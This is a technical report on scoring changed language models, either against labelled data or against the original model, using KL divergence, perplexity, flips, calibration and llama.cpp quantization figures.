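# Judging a change to a model against the data or against the original model

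## Two ways to score a changed model

Developers often change a language model after training it. They may shrink it to run on a cheaper machine, remove unwanted knowledge, or train it further on legal or medical text. They commonly measure the effect in one of two ways. They can compare the changed model's outputs with correct answers or real text to see whether the model got better or worse, or they can compare them with the original model's outputs to see how much the outputs changed.

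These two comparisons can give quite different results for the same model, and they are easy to confuse. Here, the original model is the model before the change, the modified model is the model after it, and the reference is whatever someone compares the modified model with.

### What a language model outputs

A language model takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the vocabulary is the fixed list of all of them. The model first computes a raw score z for each token, called a logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

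p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w)), where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example text "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four tokens. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens or more. Every score described below starts from the full list of probabilities, though most discard nearly all of it.

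### Six kinds of change

Three of the changes make a model smaller or reduce the computing resources it needs. Pruning removes weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that contribute little to the output. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce the output probabilities or internal activations of a larger "teacher". In *UniComp*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) compared all three, removing half of a model's weights when pruning and storing each weight in 4 bits when quantizing. Developers also combine the methods, for example by pruning a model and then distilling the intact original into the pruned version. In distillation, the teacher counts as the original model, even when the student is a separate network.

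The other three are meant to change what the model does. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) uses "unlearning" broadly, for methods that try to remove undesirable knowledge without making the model worse at anything else. Steering pushes the model's outputs towards or away from some behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs, without changing the stored weights. Fine-tuning continues training a fully trained model on new data.

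Someone who quantizes a model usually hopes its behavior won't noticeably change, while someone who fine-tunes or steers a model wants to change one aspect of its behavior and, usually, leave the rest as it was.

### Scores against the data

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), a study of compressed models whose answers changed much more than their accuracy did, names two kinds of score. *Capability* metrics measure how good a model is, and *distance* metrics measure how far it is from another model. Accuracy and perplexity are capability metrics, and both compare the model's predictions with known right answers.

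The basic capability score for a language model is cross-entropy, which measures how badly a predicted distribution Q fits a target distribution P:

H(P, Q) = −Σ P(v) ln Q(v)

When the target is real text, P gives probability 1 to the token that came next and 0 to all the others, so the sum reduces to one term, −ln Q(correct token). If the next word in the example was "all", the loss is −ln 0.44 = 0.82 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The label loss is the average of this quantity over a whole test text or a set of labelled answers. If a modified model gives "all" a probability of 0.50 instead, its loss at that position is 0.69 nats, so the change in label loss is −0.13, where a negative change is an improvement.

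Perplexity is the same information on another scale:

perplexity = exp(label loss)

In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the model gives the token "all" a probability of 0.44 and then gives the next token, "the", a probability of 0.77. The two losses are 0.82 and 0.26, their mean is 0.54, and the perplexity is exp(0.54), or about 1.72. That is roughly the uncertainty of an even choice among 1.72 tokens. Jurafsky and Martin caution that perplexity depends on how many tokens a text breaks into, so it is hard to compare two models that split text differently. This is rarely a problem with pruning and quantization, which leave the tokenizer (the program that splits the text) unchanged, but it can be one in distillation, where the student may have a different tokenizer.

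Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, is coarser because a correct answer counts the same whether the model gave it a slightly higher probability than the other options or a much higher one. MMLU, a widely used test, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law and mathematics. The model answers with a single letter, which the test program checks against the key. In tests where each option is a phrase, the program usually computes the probability of every option, corrects for length, and counts the most probable one as the model's answer.

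People usually report these scores as a difference, such as "accuracy fell by half a point". This compares the changed model with the original only indirectly, because people score each model against the labels separately and then subtract one total from the other. The difference depends only on how many questions each model got right, not which ones.

### Scores against the original model

Distance scores put the two models' outputs side by side on the same inputs. The most detailed of the common ones is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. With P as the original model's distribution and Q as the modified model's, it is

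KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) ln( P(v) / Q(v) )

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. As an invented example, take a modified model that has exchanged the probabilities of "the" and "your":

| Next token | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The rows for "all" and "that" contribute nothing. The other two contribute 0.33 × ln(0.33/0.15) = 0.260 and 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.33) = −0.118, so the KL divergence is 0.142 nats. If the true next word was "all", the label loss is 0.82 for both models, so its change is zero. The divergence from the original is the mean of the KL divergence over many positions. Swapping P and Q in the formula generally gives a different number, although it doesn't in this example. The original model comes first here unless stated otherwise.

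KL divergence has no upper limit, and a single token can dominate the sum if the original model gives it some probability and the modified model gives it almost none. For that reason, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) preferred two bounded alternatives in *Accuracy is Not Enough*. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, which equals the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the table above, it is 0.18. Jensen–Shannon divergence uses KL to compare each distribution with the average of the two. With base-2 logarithms it stays between 0 and 1, and for the table it is about 0.05.

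Qamar and colleagues also prove that grouping tokens together can never increase either of these distances. If a tester grouped "the" and "your" into one category, its probability would be 0.48 in both models, and the distance would be zero. This is one reason a change can be clear in the full distribution but not show up in a test that records only a choice among a few answers.

Coarser distance scores use only the answer each model ranks highest. Top-answer agreement is the share of inputs on which the two models rank the same answer first. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists several names for the share on which their top answers differ, including disagreement, churn and jitter. Neither score requires labels, because both only compare the models' answers with each other.

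A flip is a test item whose score changes from correct to incorrect or from incorrect to correct. Counting flips therefore requires labels, even though the result is a distance between models. *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* (2026) describes earlier work on image classification that divided changes into three types: degradation (only the original model is right), improvement (only the modified model is right), and a change from one wrong answer to another. Flips include the first two types but not the third.

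Dutta and colleagues had two reasons for the omission. In tests with free-form answers, two models rarely produce exactly the same wrong text, so nearly every question both models got wrong would count as a change. In multiple-choice tests, users may care less about which wrong answer they got. But counting changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised their multiple-choice figures by 20 to 40 percent.

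Research on distillation also distinguishes being right from matching the original model. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) separate generalization, how well a student predicts unseen data, from fidelity, how closely it matches its teacher. The term "fidelity" is useful for any of the six changes, but fidelity alone doesn't measure quality, since a modified model that reproduces every mistake of the original has perfect fidelity.

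### Seventy out of a hundred, twice

A small invented case shows why the choice of reference matters. A model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. Somebody modifies it, runs the same test and gets 70 again. The question-by-question results look like this:

| | Modified model right | Modified model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model right | 60 | 10 |
| Original model wrong | 10 | 20 |

Accuracy on the hundred questions has not changed, yet there are 20 flips. If a team had tested the original model and noted which questions needed a human check, its notes would now be wrong for 20 questions.

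The arithmetic behind this is exact. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, call the newly right answers leapfrogs and the newly wrong ones drops. They write the new score as

new score = old score + volume × (2f − 1) / N

where N is the number of questions, volume is the number of flips, and f is the share of flips that are leapfrogs. Here the volume is 20 and f is one half, so the second term vanishes and the score stays at 0.70. With the same 20 flips, 5 leapfrogs and 15 drops would have brought the score down to 0.60, and 15 leapfrogs and 5 drops would have raised it to 0.80. The flip count is the same in all three cases. A distance score has no sign, so it can't show whether a change was for the better, while a difference in accuracy shows only what is left after gains and losses have cancelled.

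Two models with 30 errors each can differ on between 0 questions, if they fail on the same 30, and 60, if they never fail on the same one. This range follows from the limits that Klabunde and colleagues give for disagreement. If the models were unrelated and their errors fell independently, we would expect them to differ on about 42 questions. Twenty differences is about half that number, which is a lot for a model that is supposed to be a copy. The possible range widens as accuracy falls. *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* points out that two models with 50 percent accuracy on a yes-or-no task could disagree on every question.

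Two models can also agree often just because both are often right, so high agreement does not prove that one inherited its behaviour from the other. Stanton and colleagues imagine three models trained independently, with accuracies of 55, 75 and 95 percent. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60 percent of the items, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70 percent.

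### When neither reference will do

For some changes, the labels and the original model are both poor targets. Suppose a company has to remove the influence of certain documents from a model. The original model has learned from them, so staying close to it on questions about those documents would mean failure, and high accuracy on those questions is no better as a goal. In *Position*, a paper on how loosely researchers use the term "machine unlearning", Yoon, Jun and No (2026) use a third model as the reference, one retrained from scratch without the documents. That model might still answer some of the questions correctly from what it learned elsewhere, so the target isn't necessarily zero accuracy. Retraining a large model is expensive, though, and unlearning methods exist largely to avoid that expense.

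## How the two scores are related, and four ways they come apart

A one-line equation relates the change in label loss to the divergence from the original model. It uses three distributions over the next token: p from the original model, q from the modified model, and d, the true distribution, which is how often each token actually follows the text so far. We can't observe d directly for ordinary text because most passages occur only once, but each actual next token in a test text is a sample from it.

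### The identity

Averaged over those draws, the original model's label loss is −Σ d ln p and the modified model's is −Σ d ln q. The difference is

change in label loss = Σ d ln(p/q)

The KL divergence contains the same logarithm with different weights:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

For each token, ln(p/q) measures how far the modification pushed the token's probability down, and it is negative if the probability rose. Label loss weights this by how often the token really comes next, while KL weights it by the probability the original model gave the token. Writing d as p + (d − p) joins the two formulas:

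change in label loss = KL(p ‖ q) + Σ (d − p) ln(p/q)

This is exact for changes of any size. The KL divergence is never negative, but the sum after it can have either sign. We call that sum the correction term because it is negative when the modification mostly raises tokens the original underrated and lowers tokens it overrated, and positive when the modification makes the original's errors worse.

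If the original model is perfect, so that p = d, the correction term is zero. Any modification then raises the expected label loss by exactly the KL divergence, so the two scores agree.

Stanton and colleagues note that label loss is the KL divergence from the data to the model, plus a constant. We can therefore also picture d, p and q as the corners of a triangle. The change in label loss compares the side from d to q with the side from d to p, and the divergence from the original is the third side, from p to q. We can't tell from the length of that side alone which model is closer to d.

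### Four cases in nats

The following invented cases show how far apart the scores can be.

| What the modification does | Change in label loss | KL(p ‖ q) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects an overconfident prediction | −0.092 | 0.085 |
| Helps at one position, hurts at another | 0 | 0.026 |
| Swaps two tokens that are not the label | 0 | 0.58 |
| Nearly eliminates a rare correct token | +6.9 | 0.006 |

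In the overconfident case, the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The true frequencies are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the modified model matches them exactly. The change in label loss is 0.5 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.1/0.2), or 0.1682 − 0.1216 − 0.1386 = −0.092. The KL divergence uses the same logarithms but weights them by 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 = 0.085. The correction term is the change in label loss minus the divergence, or −0.177. A team that looked only at the divergence would conclude that the modification had done some damage, although it reduced the expected label loss to its minimum.

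If the two models stay the same and only the true frequencies change, the KL divergence remains 0.085, but the effect on the label loss changes. If the true frequencies were 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03, the original model would have been underconfident, and the modification would raise the label loss by 0.254. If they were 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, about halfway between the two models' predictions, the label loss would barely change.

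Cancellation needs at least two positions. Suppose that each position has two possible tokens and the original model gives each token a probability of 0.5. The modified model gives the correct token 0.625 at one position and 0.4 at the other. The loss falls by ln(0.625/0.5) = 0.223 at the first and rises by ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223 at the second, so the mean doesn't change and the perplexity stays at 2. The KL divergences are 0.032 and 0.020. KL divergence is never negative, so these can't cancel, and their mean is 0.026.

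The swap has by far the largest divergence of the four. The label keeps its probability of 0.6, while two other tokens exchange probabilities, one falling from 0.35 to 0.05 and the other rising from 0.05 to 0.35. The divergence is 0.35 ln 7 − 0.05 ln 7, or 0.58. A program that always picks the most probable token would pick the same one as before, but a program that samples from the distribution would pick the token that rose 35% of the time instead of 5%.

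Label loss misses the swap only because it uses a single label. If the same context came up a hundred times and the original model's probabilities were right, the loss would stay the same 60 times, rise by 1.95 35 times, and fall by 1.95 5 times. The average rise is 0.58, which is again the KL divergence. Label loss can therefore detect this kind of change over a long and varied enough text, but not in a test where the same token is always the right answer.

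In the last case, the correct token's probability falls from 0.001 to 0.000001, and the other tokens gain the difference in proportion to their old probabilities. The loss on the correct token rises by ln 1000 = 6.9. The KL divergence weights the same logarithm by the token's original probability, 0.001, and the other tokens' small gains offset part of the result, so the divergence is only 0.0069 − 0.0010 = 0.0059.

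That small figure is reasonable as an average. The mean loss rises by 0.006 nats if the token comes up once in a thousand times, as the original model predicted. But someone may care about those cases in particular, for example in a test of obscure facts, where the loss rises by 6.9 nats on each such question. Accuracy on freely written answers wouldn't reveal the change either, since a token with a probability of 0.001 was almost never the model's answer. A multiple-choice test might reveal it if all the options are improbable and the program only compares them with each other.

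### When the original model is calibrated

How much the correction term matters in practice depends largely on calibration. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies of outcomes, so that 70 percent of the tokens it gives a probability of 70 percent do come next. This is a weaker condition than p = d. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives the example of a model that ignores the context and always predicts each token with its overall frequency. This model is fully calibrated but nearly useless.

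An invented example shows how this affects the identity. Suppose a text contains two equally common kinds of passage. The next token is always A in one kind and always B in the other. The original model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each in both kinds, so it is calibrated. Three modified models each raise the probability of one of the two tokens to 0.9.

| Token the modified model raises | Change in label loss | KL(p ‖ q) |
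|---|---|---|
| The right one | −0.59 | 0.51 |
| The wrong one | +1.61 | 0.51 |
| One picked at random | +0.51 | 0.51 |

The two scores agree only for the random pick. So with a calibrated original, the divergence equals the expected rise in label loss if the change adds no information about the original's mistakes, whether to fix them or to make them worse. Rounding the weights plausibly meets that condition, but further training usually doesn't, since its purpose is to add such information.

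Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove a closely related result in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose a model is 70 percent confident on a set of questions and right on 60 percent of them. A rule that takes some probability away from the favoured answer whenever the confidence is 70 percent would then lower the model's loss. They call a model locally loss-optimal if no rule in a given family can lower its loss, and prove that this is equivalent to being calibrated in the corresponding sense.

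One direction of the proof follows from the identity. Such a rule adds w(v) to the log-probability of each answer v, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The correction term then reduces to −Σ (d − p) w, which averages to zero for a calibrated model because w depends only on the model's confidence. Only the KL divergence remains, and it can't be negative, so the rule can't lower the average loss.

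This also suggests why ordinary pretraining should produce calibrated models. Training that minimizes cross-entropy would have found any correction that simple. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes the same argument with a single adjustment, which multiplies every probability above a threshold by a factor s and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The slope of the loss at s = 1 is the total probability the model gives the outcomes above the threshold minus their true total probability. Unless the two totals match, a small change in s lowers the loss.

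There is fairly strong evidence that base models, which have had only pretraining, are generally well calibrated. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated 45 public checkpoints from four groups of models, which reduced the loss by less than 0.34 percent. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping answers with the same meaning. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems.

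A calibrated model can still be far from p = d, so a well-chosen modification can still correct a lot. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. In the model families that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied, the loss above that estimated minimum shrinks by a factor of only about 1.5 to 2 for every tenfold increase in parameters.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested models that had been trained further for use as assistants, but many of these were overconfident. In one lineage based on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version that had also undergone direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour answers people preferred over ones they rejected. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints OpenAI's charts of GPT-4, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning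 and worse calibration after it. Some of the poor calibration may come from the chat format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that assistants often begin with "Certainly" or "Sure", which makes the probability of the first token a poor guide to accuracy. It adds that earlier studies had tested these models only in that format.

In the first of the four cases, the original model is overconfident. Any change that flattens its distribution a little, even by accident, can lower the label loss while increasing the divergence from the original. If an assistant model's loss improves after compression, that doesn't necessarily mean the model has learned anything.

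### A test on quantized models

Quantization offers a direct check of the identity. *Perplexity*, the help page for a testing tool in llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs language models, lists both scores for many quantized versions of Meta's Llama models on the same Wikipedia text. The change in label loss is the logarithm of the quantized model's perplexity divided by the original's. The number in each quantization format's name is roughly its bits per weight.

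| Model and format | Change in label loss | KL(p ‖ q) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, q6_K | 0.0024 | 0.0021 |
| Llama 2 7B, q4_K_M | 0.0141 | 0.0127 |
| Llama 2 7B, q2_K | 0.103 | 0.109 |
| Llama 3 8B, q6_K | 0.0035 | 0.0055 |
| Llama 3 8B, q4_K_M | 0.0278 | 0.0313 |
| Llama 3 8B, q2_K | 0.448 | 0.445 |
| Llama 3 8B, iq1_S | 2.28 | 2.25 |

The two scores stay close over three orders of magnitude. They are within about 1 percent of each other even for iq1_S, which raises the perplexity from 6 to about 61 and leaves the model close to useless. So the rounding errors were almost unrelated to the models' prediction errors on this text. But for Llama 3 at q4_K_M the gap between the scores is −0.0035, about five times the stated uncertainty, while for Llama 2 in the same format it is positive.

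When both scores come from the same text, this subtraction gives an estimate of the correction term. A clearly negative value means the modification repaired some of the original model's errors, and a clearly positive value means it made them worse. We would expect random damage to give a value near zero.

The pattern is much harder to see at individual tokens. For a small random change, the loss at each token typically moves by about the square root of twice the KL divergence. If the divergence is 0.02 nats, the loss at a single token rises or falls by around 0.2 nats, while the average loss rises by 0.02. A plot of the individual changes would look like symmetric noise, as it did to Dutta and colleagues when they plotted them for quantized models.

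The comparison so far concerns predictions on text that people wrote. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, asked whether a model's uncertainty while it generates text matches its label loss on human text. Earlier work had found a mismatch, with uncertainty per token rising as the generated text got longer and worse. Cao and colleagues measured this mismatch in models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that increasing model size did little to reduce it. A model can therefore be well calibrated on a test text but poorly calibrated on a long passage of its own writing. A divergence measured on generated text won't necessarily predict a rise in label loss.

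### What happens for small changes to the weights

The same relationship looks different when we describe the modification as a small change Δ to the model's weights. The standard approximation for small steps gives

change in label loss ≈ g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

KL(p ‖ q) ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

Here g is the gradient, which lists the slope of the label loss with respect to each weight. H is the Hessian, which describes how those slopes change, or the curvature of the loss. F is the Fisher information matrix, which serves as the curvature for the KL divergence.

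The divergence has no slope term because it is zero when Δ = 0 and can't be negative. The original model minimizes it by definition, however good or bad that model is. The label loss has a slope wherever the original model's errors on the test data leave room for improvement.

The difference shows up in a model with a single weight, the logit for "yes" versus "no". The original model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, and the true frequency of "yes" is 0.8.

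| Change to the logit | Change in label loss | KL(p ‖ q) |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | −0.0090 | 0.0010 |
| −0.1 | +0.0111 | 0.0011 |
| +0.01 | −0.00099 | 0.00001 |

A step towards the truth and an equal step away from it have almost the same divergence from the original model. If the step is ten times smaller, the change in label loss is about nine times smaller, but the divergence is a hundred times smaller. A small step towards the truth can therefore change the loss by much more than its divergence.

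The Fisher matrix is the gradient of ln p for a label, multiplied by itself (as a column times a row) and averaged over the contexts, with labels drawn from the model's own distribution. In the example, the gradient is 0.3 when the label is "yes" and −0.7 when it is "no". The Fisher information is therefore 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × (−0.7)² = 0.21, and half of that times 0.1² is 0.00105, in line with the table.

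*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) shows that F and H are both averages of the same second derivatives of the loss, but H uses labels from the data and F uses labels from the model. If the model matched the data exactly, F and H would be equal and the gradient would be zero, so the two scores would agree again. The paper also shows that swapping the two models in the KL formula doesn't change the approximation. Their order matters only for larger changes.

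### The "empirical Fisher" is something else

Many researchers who want the Fisher matrix instead compute one that uses the real labels from the data, called the empirical Fisher. In the example above, it would be 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.17 instead of 0.21. In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) argue that the name is misleading because an average over real labels does not estimate an average over the model's own predictions.

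The empirical Fisher and the true Fisher converge if the model can represent the true distribution and has seen enough data. Kunstner and colleagues consider this unlikely for large neural networks. When a regression model fits every training point exactly, the empirical Fisher goes to zero, while the true Fisher approaches the real curvature. In a logistic regression with a badly specified model, they found that the empirical Fisher could be far off even at the best possible fit and with plenty of data. The empirical Fisher also doesn't save computation, since drawing one label per input from the model takes the same amount of computation as using the real label and gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher.

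Dataset labels are therefore the wrong labels for approximating the divergence from the original model, because they mix information about the data into a quantity that should depend only on the model and the inputs.

How much the mistake costs in practice is less clear. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared several versions in elastic weight consolidation, a method for training a network on new tasks without losing old ones. The method adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

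(λ/2) Σ F(i,i) (θ(i) − θ_old(i))²

Moving a weight θ(i) away from its old value adds a penalty proportional to its diagonal entry in the Fisher matrix, and λ sets the overall strength. This penalty is the small-step formula for the KL divergence, except that it leaves out interactions between different weights.

After a small image network learned five tasks in a row, its average accuracy was 69.5 percent without the penalty, 83.3 percent with the empirical Fisher and 84.9 percent with the exact one. Drawing a single label per image from the model gave 83.8 percent, which van de Ven didn't consider a conclusive gain over the empirical version. On an easier set of tasks, all the versions reached about 99 percent. Using the dataset's labels instead of the model's therefore lowered accuracy by a point or two at most, much less than removing the penalty did. But a common shortcut that squares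 the gradients of whole batches needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact method did, so a value copied from someone else's code can be badly wrong.

### Why a KL penalty also resists improvements

Elastic weight consolidation penalizes the square of each weight's movement, so the direction of the movement makes no difference. The same is true of a penalty on the KL divergence itself, at least for small steps. If the original model still had something to learn about the old tasks, the penalty discourages learning it just as strongly as it discourages forgetting.

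In the one-weight example, the small-step formula puts the lowest label loss at a logit change of about +0.48. Adding the KL divergence to the loss with equal weight halves the best change to about +0.24, so the model makes only half the correction that the labels support. In general, a penalty of weight β divides the step by 1 + β.

This drawback may well be acceptable. When people fine-tune a model, they often have no labels for most of what it could already do. Without labels, they can't tell a helpful movement from a harmful one, but they can compare the new model with the original on any input. Penalizing all movement is then a sensible precaution if the original was good, but the more errors the original made, the more corrections the penalty discourages.

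### What each score misses by construction

Label loss lets gains hide losses and misses shifts among the other tokens, and it also treats the test text as the correct answer. According to the llama.cpp page, fine-tuned models typically have higher perplexity even when people rate their outputs as better. Cao and colleagues describe a similar conflict, in which the common practice of cutting off the least probable tokens during generation improves the quality of the text but increases the label loss.

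The KL divergence has no sign, and tokens that the original model gave very low probability contribute little to it. This was true of the rare correct token that the modified model lost in the last of the four cases, and it is also true of tokens that a modified model gains. Suppose the modified model gives 30 percent to a token that the original gave one chance in a million, and scales down everything else to make room. The divergence is about 0.36 nats, or −ln 0.7. It is the same whether that token is the right answer or an insult, and it barely changes if a thousand equally improbable tokens share the 30 percent.

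Faults that both models share don't show up in either comparison. If a model assigns 95 percent probability to the wrong capital of Australia both before and after quantization, and its other probabilities are also unchanged, the divergence and the change in label loss are both zero. The fault shows up only in the label loss itself, which is at least 3 nats on that question for both models.

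## Taking the measurement: text, direction, precision and noise

To measure a modified model's divergence from the original, the tester runs the original over a text and saves its logits at every position, then runs the modified model over the same text, computes the KL divergence at each position and averages the results. Both models see the same preceding tokens at every position, even where they would have written something else. This method, called teacher forcing, keeps one unusual prediction from changing everything the modified model reads afterwards.

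The perplexity tool in llama.cpp compares a modified model with the original using two commands. The first runs the 16-bit original with the option `--kl-divergence-base` and a file name, and saves the logits to that file. The second runs the modified model with the same option and file name, and adds `--kl-divergence`. Contributors normally use the test portion of Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The logits file holds a number for every token in the vocabulary at every scored position. It takes up 11 GiB for Llama 2 and 37 GiB for Llama 3, whose vocabulary is about four times as large.

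Once the file exists, nobody needs to run the original again, but a bad file makes every comparison that uses it unreliable. JohannesGaessler, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, published such files so that other people could test quantized models without running the 16-bit versions. The file for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct came from a machine that may have been unstable. JohannesGaessler deleted it and warned that any conclusions drawn from it might be wrong.

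The result for each position is worth keeping as well as the average. *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026) applies the same procedure to models that predict amino acids, using real protein sequences as the text. It records the KL divergence at each position next to the entropy of the original, full-precision model's distribution, −Σ p ln p, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly across the amino acids. Comparing the two shows whether the divergence comes mainly from positions where the original model rated no amino acid as clearly the most likely.

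### Which text

With human-written text, one run gives both the change in label loss and the divergence. But the original model would rarely write such text itself. Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues (2023), in *Divergent Token Metrics*, compared Wikipedia passages with the continuations that Llama 2 13B wrote for them, and the two usually differed almost from the start. In an example with the smaller 7B model, the prompt ends with "The church was". Wikipedia continues with "dedicated in April 1860", Llama 2 with "built in the Gothic Revival style", and an 8-bit version of Llama 2 with "originally located on 25th Street".

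The alternative is to let the original write the text. If it samples each token from its own distribution, the result has an exact meaning:

KL between the two models' distributions over whole texts = expected sum of KL(p ‖ q) over the positions

The simplest way to estimate the KL divergence between two language models is to sample texts from one model and add up ln(p/q) over the sampled tokens, but the total can be negative for a particular text. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) replaces each logarithm with the full KL divergence at that position, which lowers the variance without changing the expected value.

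Many testers use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable token. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses greedy output for some of its 54 pairs of model and text and natural text for the others. Greedy output is convenient because it is repeatable, but it covers only one of the texts the model could produce, so the average divergence over it no longer estimates the divergence between whole texts.

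The choice of text can change the measured divergence a lot. Suppose a modification causes a divergence of 0.001 nats at easy positions, where the original model's prediction is nearly certain, and 0.05 nats at hard ones, where it is uncertain. The mean is 0.0059 nats on a text where 90 percent of positions are easy, and 0.0206 on a text where 60 percent are, over three times as much for the same two models. A model's own greedy output probably contains more easy positions than human writing does, so we expect it to give lower figures.

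For an assistant, the most relevant text is usually a set of realistic prompts with answers, and it makes sense to average only over the answers, since the model doesn't have to write the questions. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) does this when it compares a model's predictions for spoken and written versions of the same questions. Deiseroth and colleagues also skip the first 100 tokens of each text, because people rarely use a model with an empty prompt.

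The test text should also differ from any text that guided the modification. When llama.cpp quantizes a model, it can use an importance matrix, a record of which weights matter most on a sample text, to round those weights more carefully. For Llama 3 8B in the q2_K format, a matrix made from Wikitext lowers the divergence from 0.445 to about 0.33. The divergence was also measured on Wikitext, so part of this improvement might not carry over to code or conversation.

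### Which direction

KL(modified ‖ original) reverses the order of the two models, so it weights each token by the modified model's probability instead of the original's. The table shows both directions for the earlier example, a token whose probability rises from one in a million to 30 percent, and for the opposite change.

| Change | KL(original ‖ modified) | KL(modified ‖ original) | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
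|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a token at 30% | 0.36 | 3.53 | 0.17 |
| Drops a token that had 30% | 3.53 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

The usual direction of KL divergence, with the original model first, heavily penalizes a modified model for losing something the original would have written. The reverse direction penalizes it for writing things the original would not. Jensen–Shannon divergence, given here with base-2 logarithms, treats both cases alike. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), which is about comparing generated text with real text, calls the two directions coverage mismatch and fidelity mismatch. Its use of "fidelity" is narrower than the one in this report.

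*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips* puts the original first because it studies how compression disturbs the original's decisions. That is a good default for compression. The reverse direction is more sensitive to new behaviour in the modified model, such as insults or invented citations. Both directions use the same two sets of logits, so a tester can report both with almost no extra computation. But if the new behaviour appears only in texts the original would never have started, neither direction will detect it on a fixed text, and the tester needs texts that the modified model wrote.

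### Averages and tails

A mean of 0.03 nats could come from a slight shift everywhere or from large shifts at a few positions. The tool in llama.cpp therefore also lists percentiles of the change in the correct token's probability. These are the figures for Llama 3 8B, in percentage points:

| Format | 0.1st percentile | 1st percentile | Median | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
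| q8_0 | −6.6 | −3.7 | 0.0 | +3.5 | +6.4 |
| q4_K_M | −56.1 | −19.6 | 0.0 | +12.1 | +27.1 |
| q2_K | −98.9 | −87.2 | −2.5 | +25.9 | +50.0 |

At q4_K_M, the correct token's probability hardly changes at a typical position, but at one position in a thousand it falls by at least 56 percentage points. According to the llama.cpp page, symmetric percentiles mean that quantization is essentially adding noise, while much larger losses than gains mean the model is getting worse. By that standard, the effect of q8_0 is close to pure noise, q4_K_M causes somewhat larger losses than gains, and q2_K clearly damages the model.

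The largest change is less useful because it depends on one position. For Llama 2 7B at q8_0, the largest gain is 44 points, but the 99.9th percentile is only 3.4.

A signed score can also distinguish formats that have the same divergence. For Llama 3 8B, q4_0 and q4_1 both have a mean KL divergence of 0.072, but the probability of the correct token falls by an average of 1.6 percentage points in q4_0 and 0.9 in q4_1.

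The tool reports narrow error bars, such as 0.0313 ± 0.0002 for q4_K_M. They assume that the divergences at individual tokens follow a bell curve, which is doubtful given the long tail, and they don't measure how the result would change on another text. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips* is stricter. It tests 802 compressed configurations but treats only its 54 model-text pairs as independent, because configurations tested on the same pair have the same easy and hard positions.

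### From divergence to changed tokens

Top-token agreement is easier to picture than KL divergence, and llama.cpp prints it under the name "Same top p". *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips* compares the number of changed top tokens with the square root of the KL divergence and calls the ratio a conversion factor. For Llama 3 8B, the llama.cpp figures give these ratios:

| Format | KL(p ‖ q) | Top token differs | Share that differs / √KL |
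|---|---|---|---|
| q8_0 | 0.0014 | 2.3% | 0.63 |
| q6_K | 0.0055 | 4.0% | 0.54 |
| q4_K_M | 0.0313 | 8.1% | 0.46 |
| q2_K | 0.445 | 28.9% | 0.43 |

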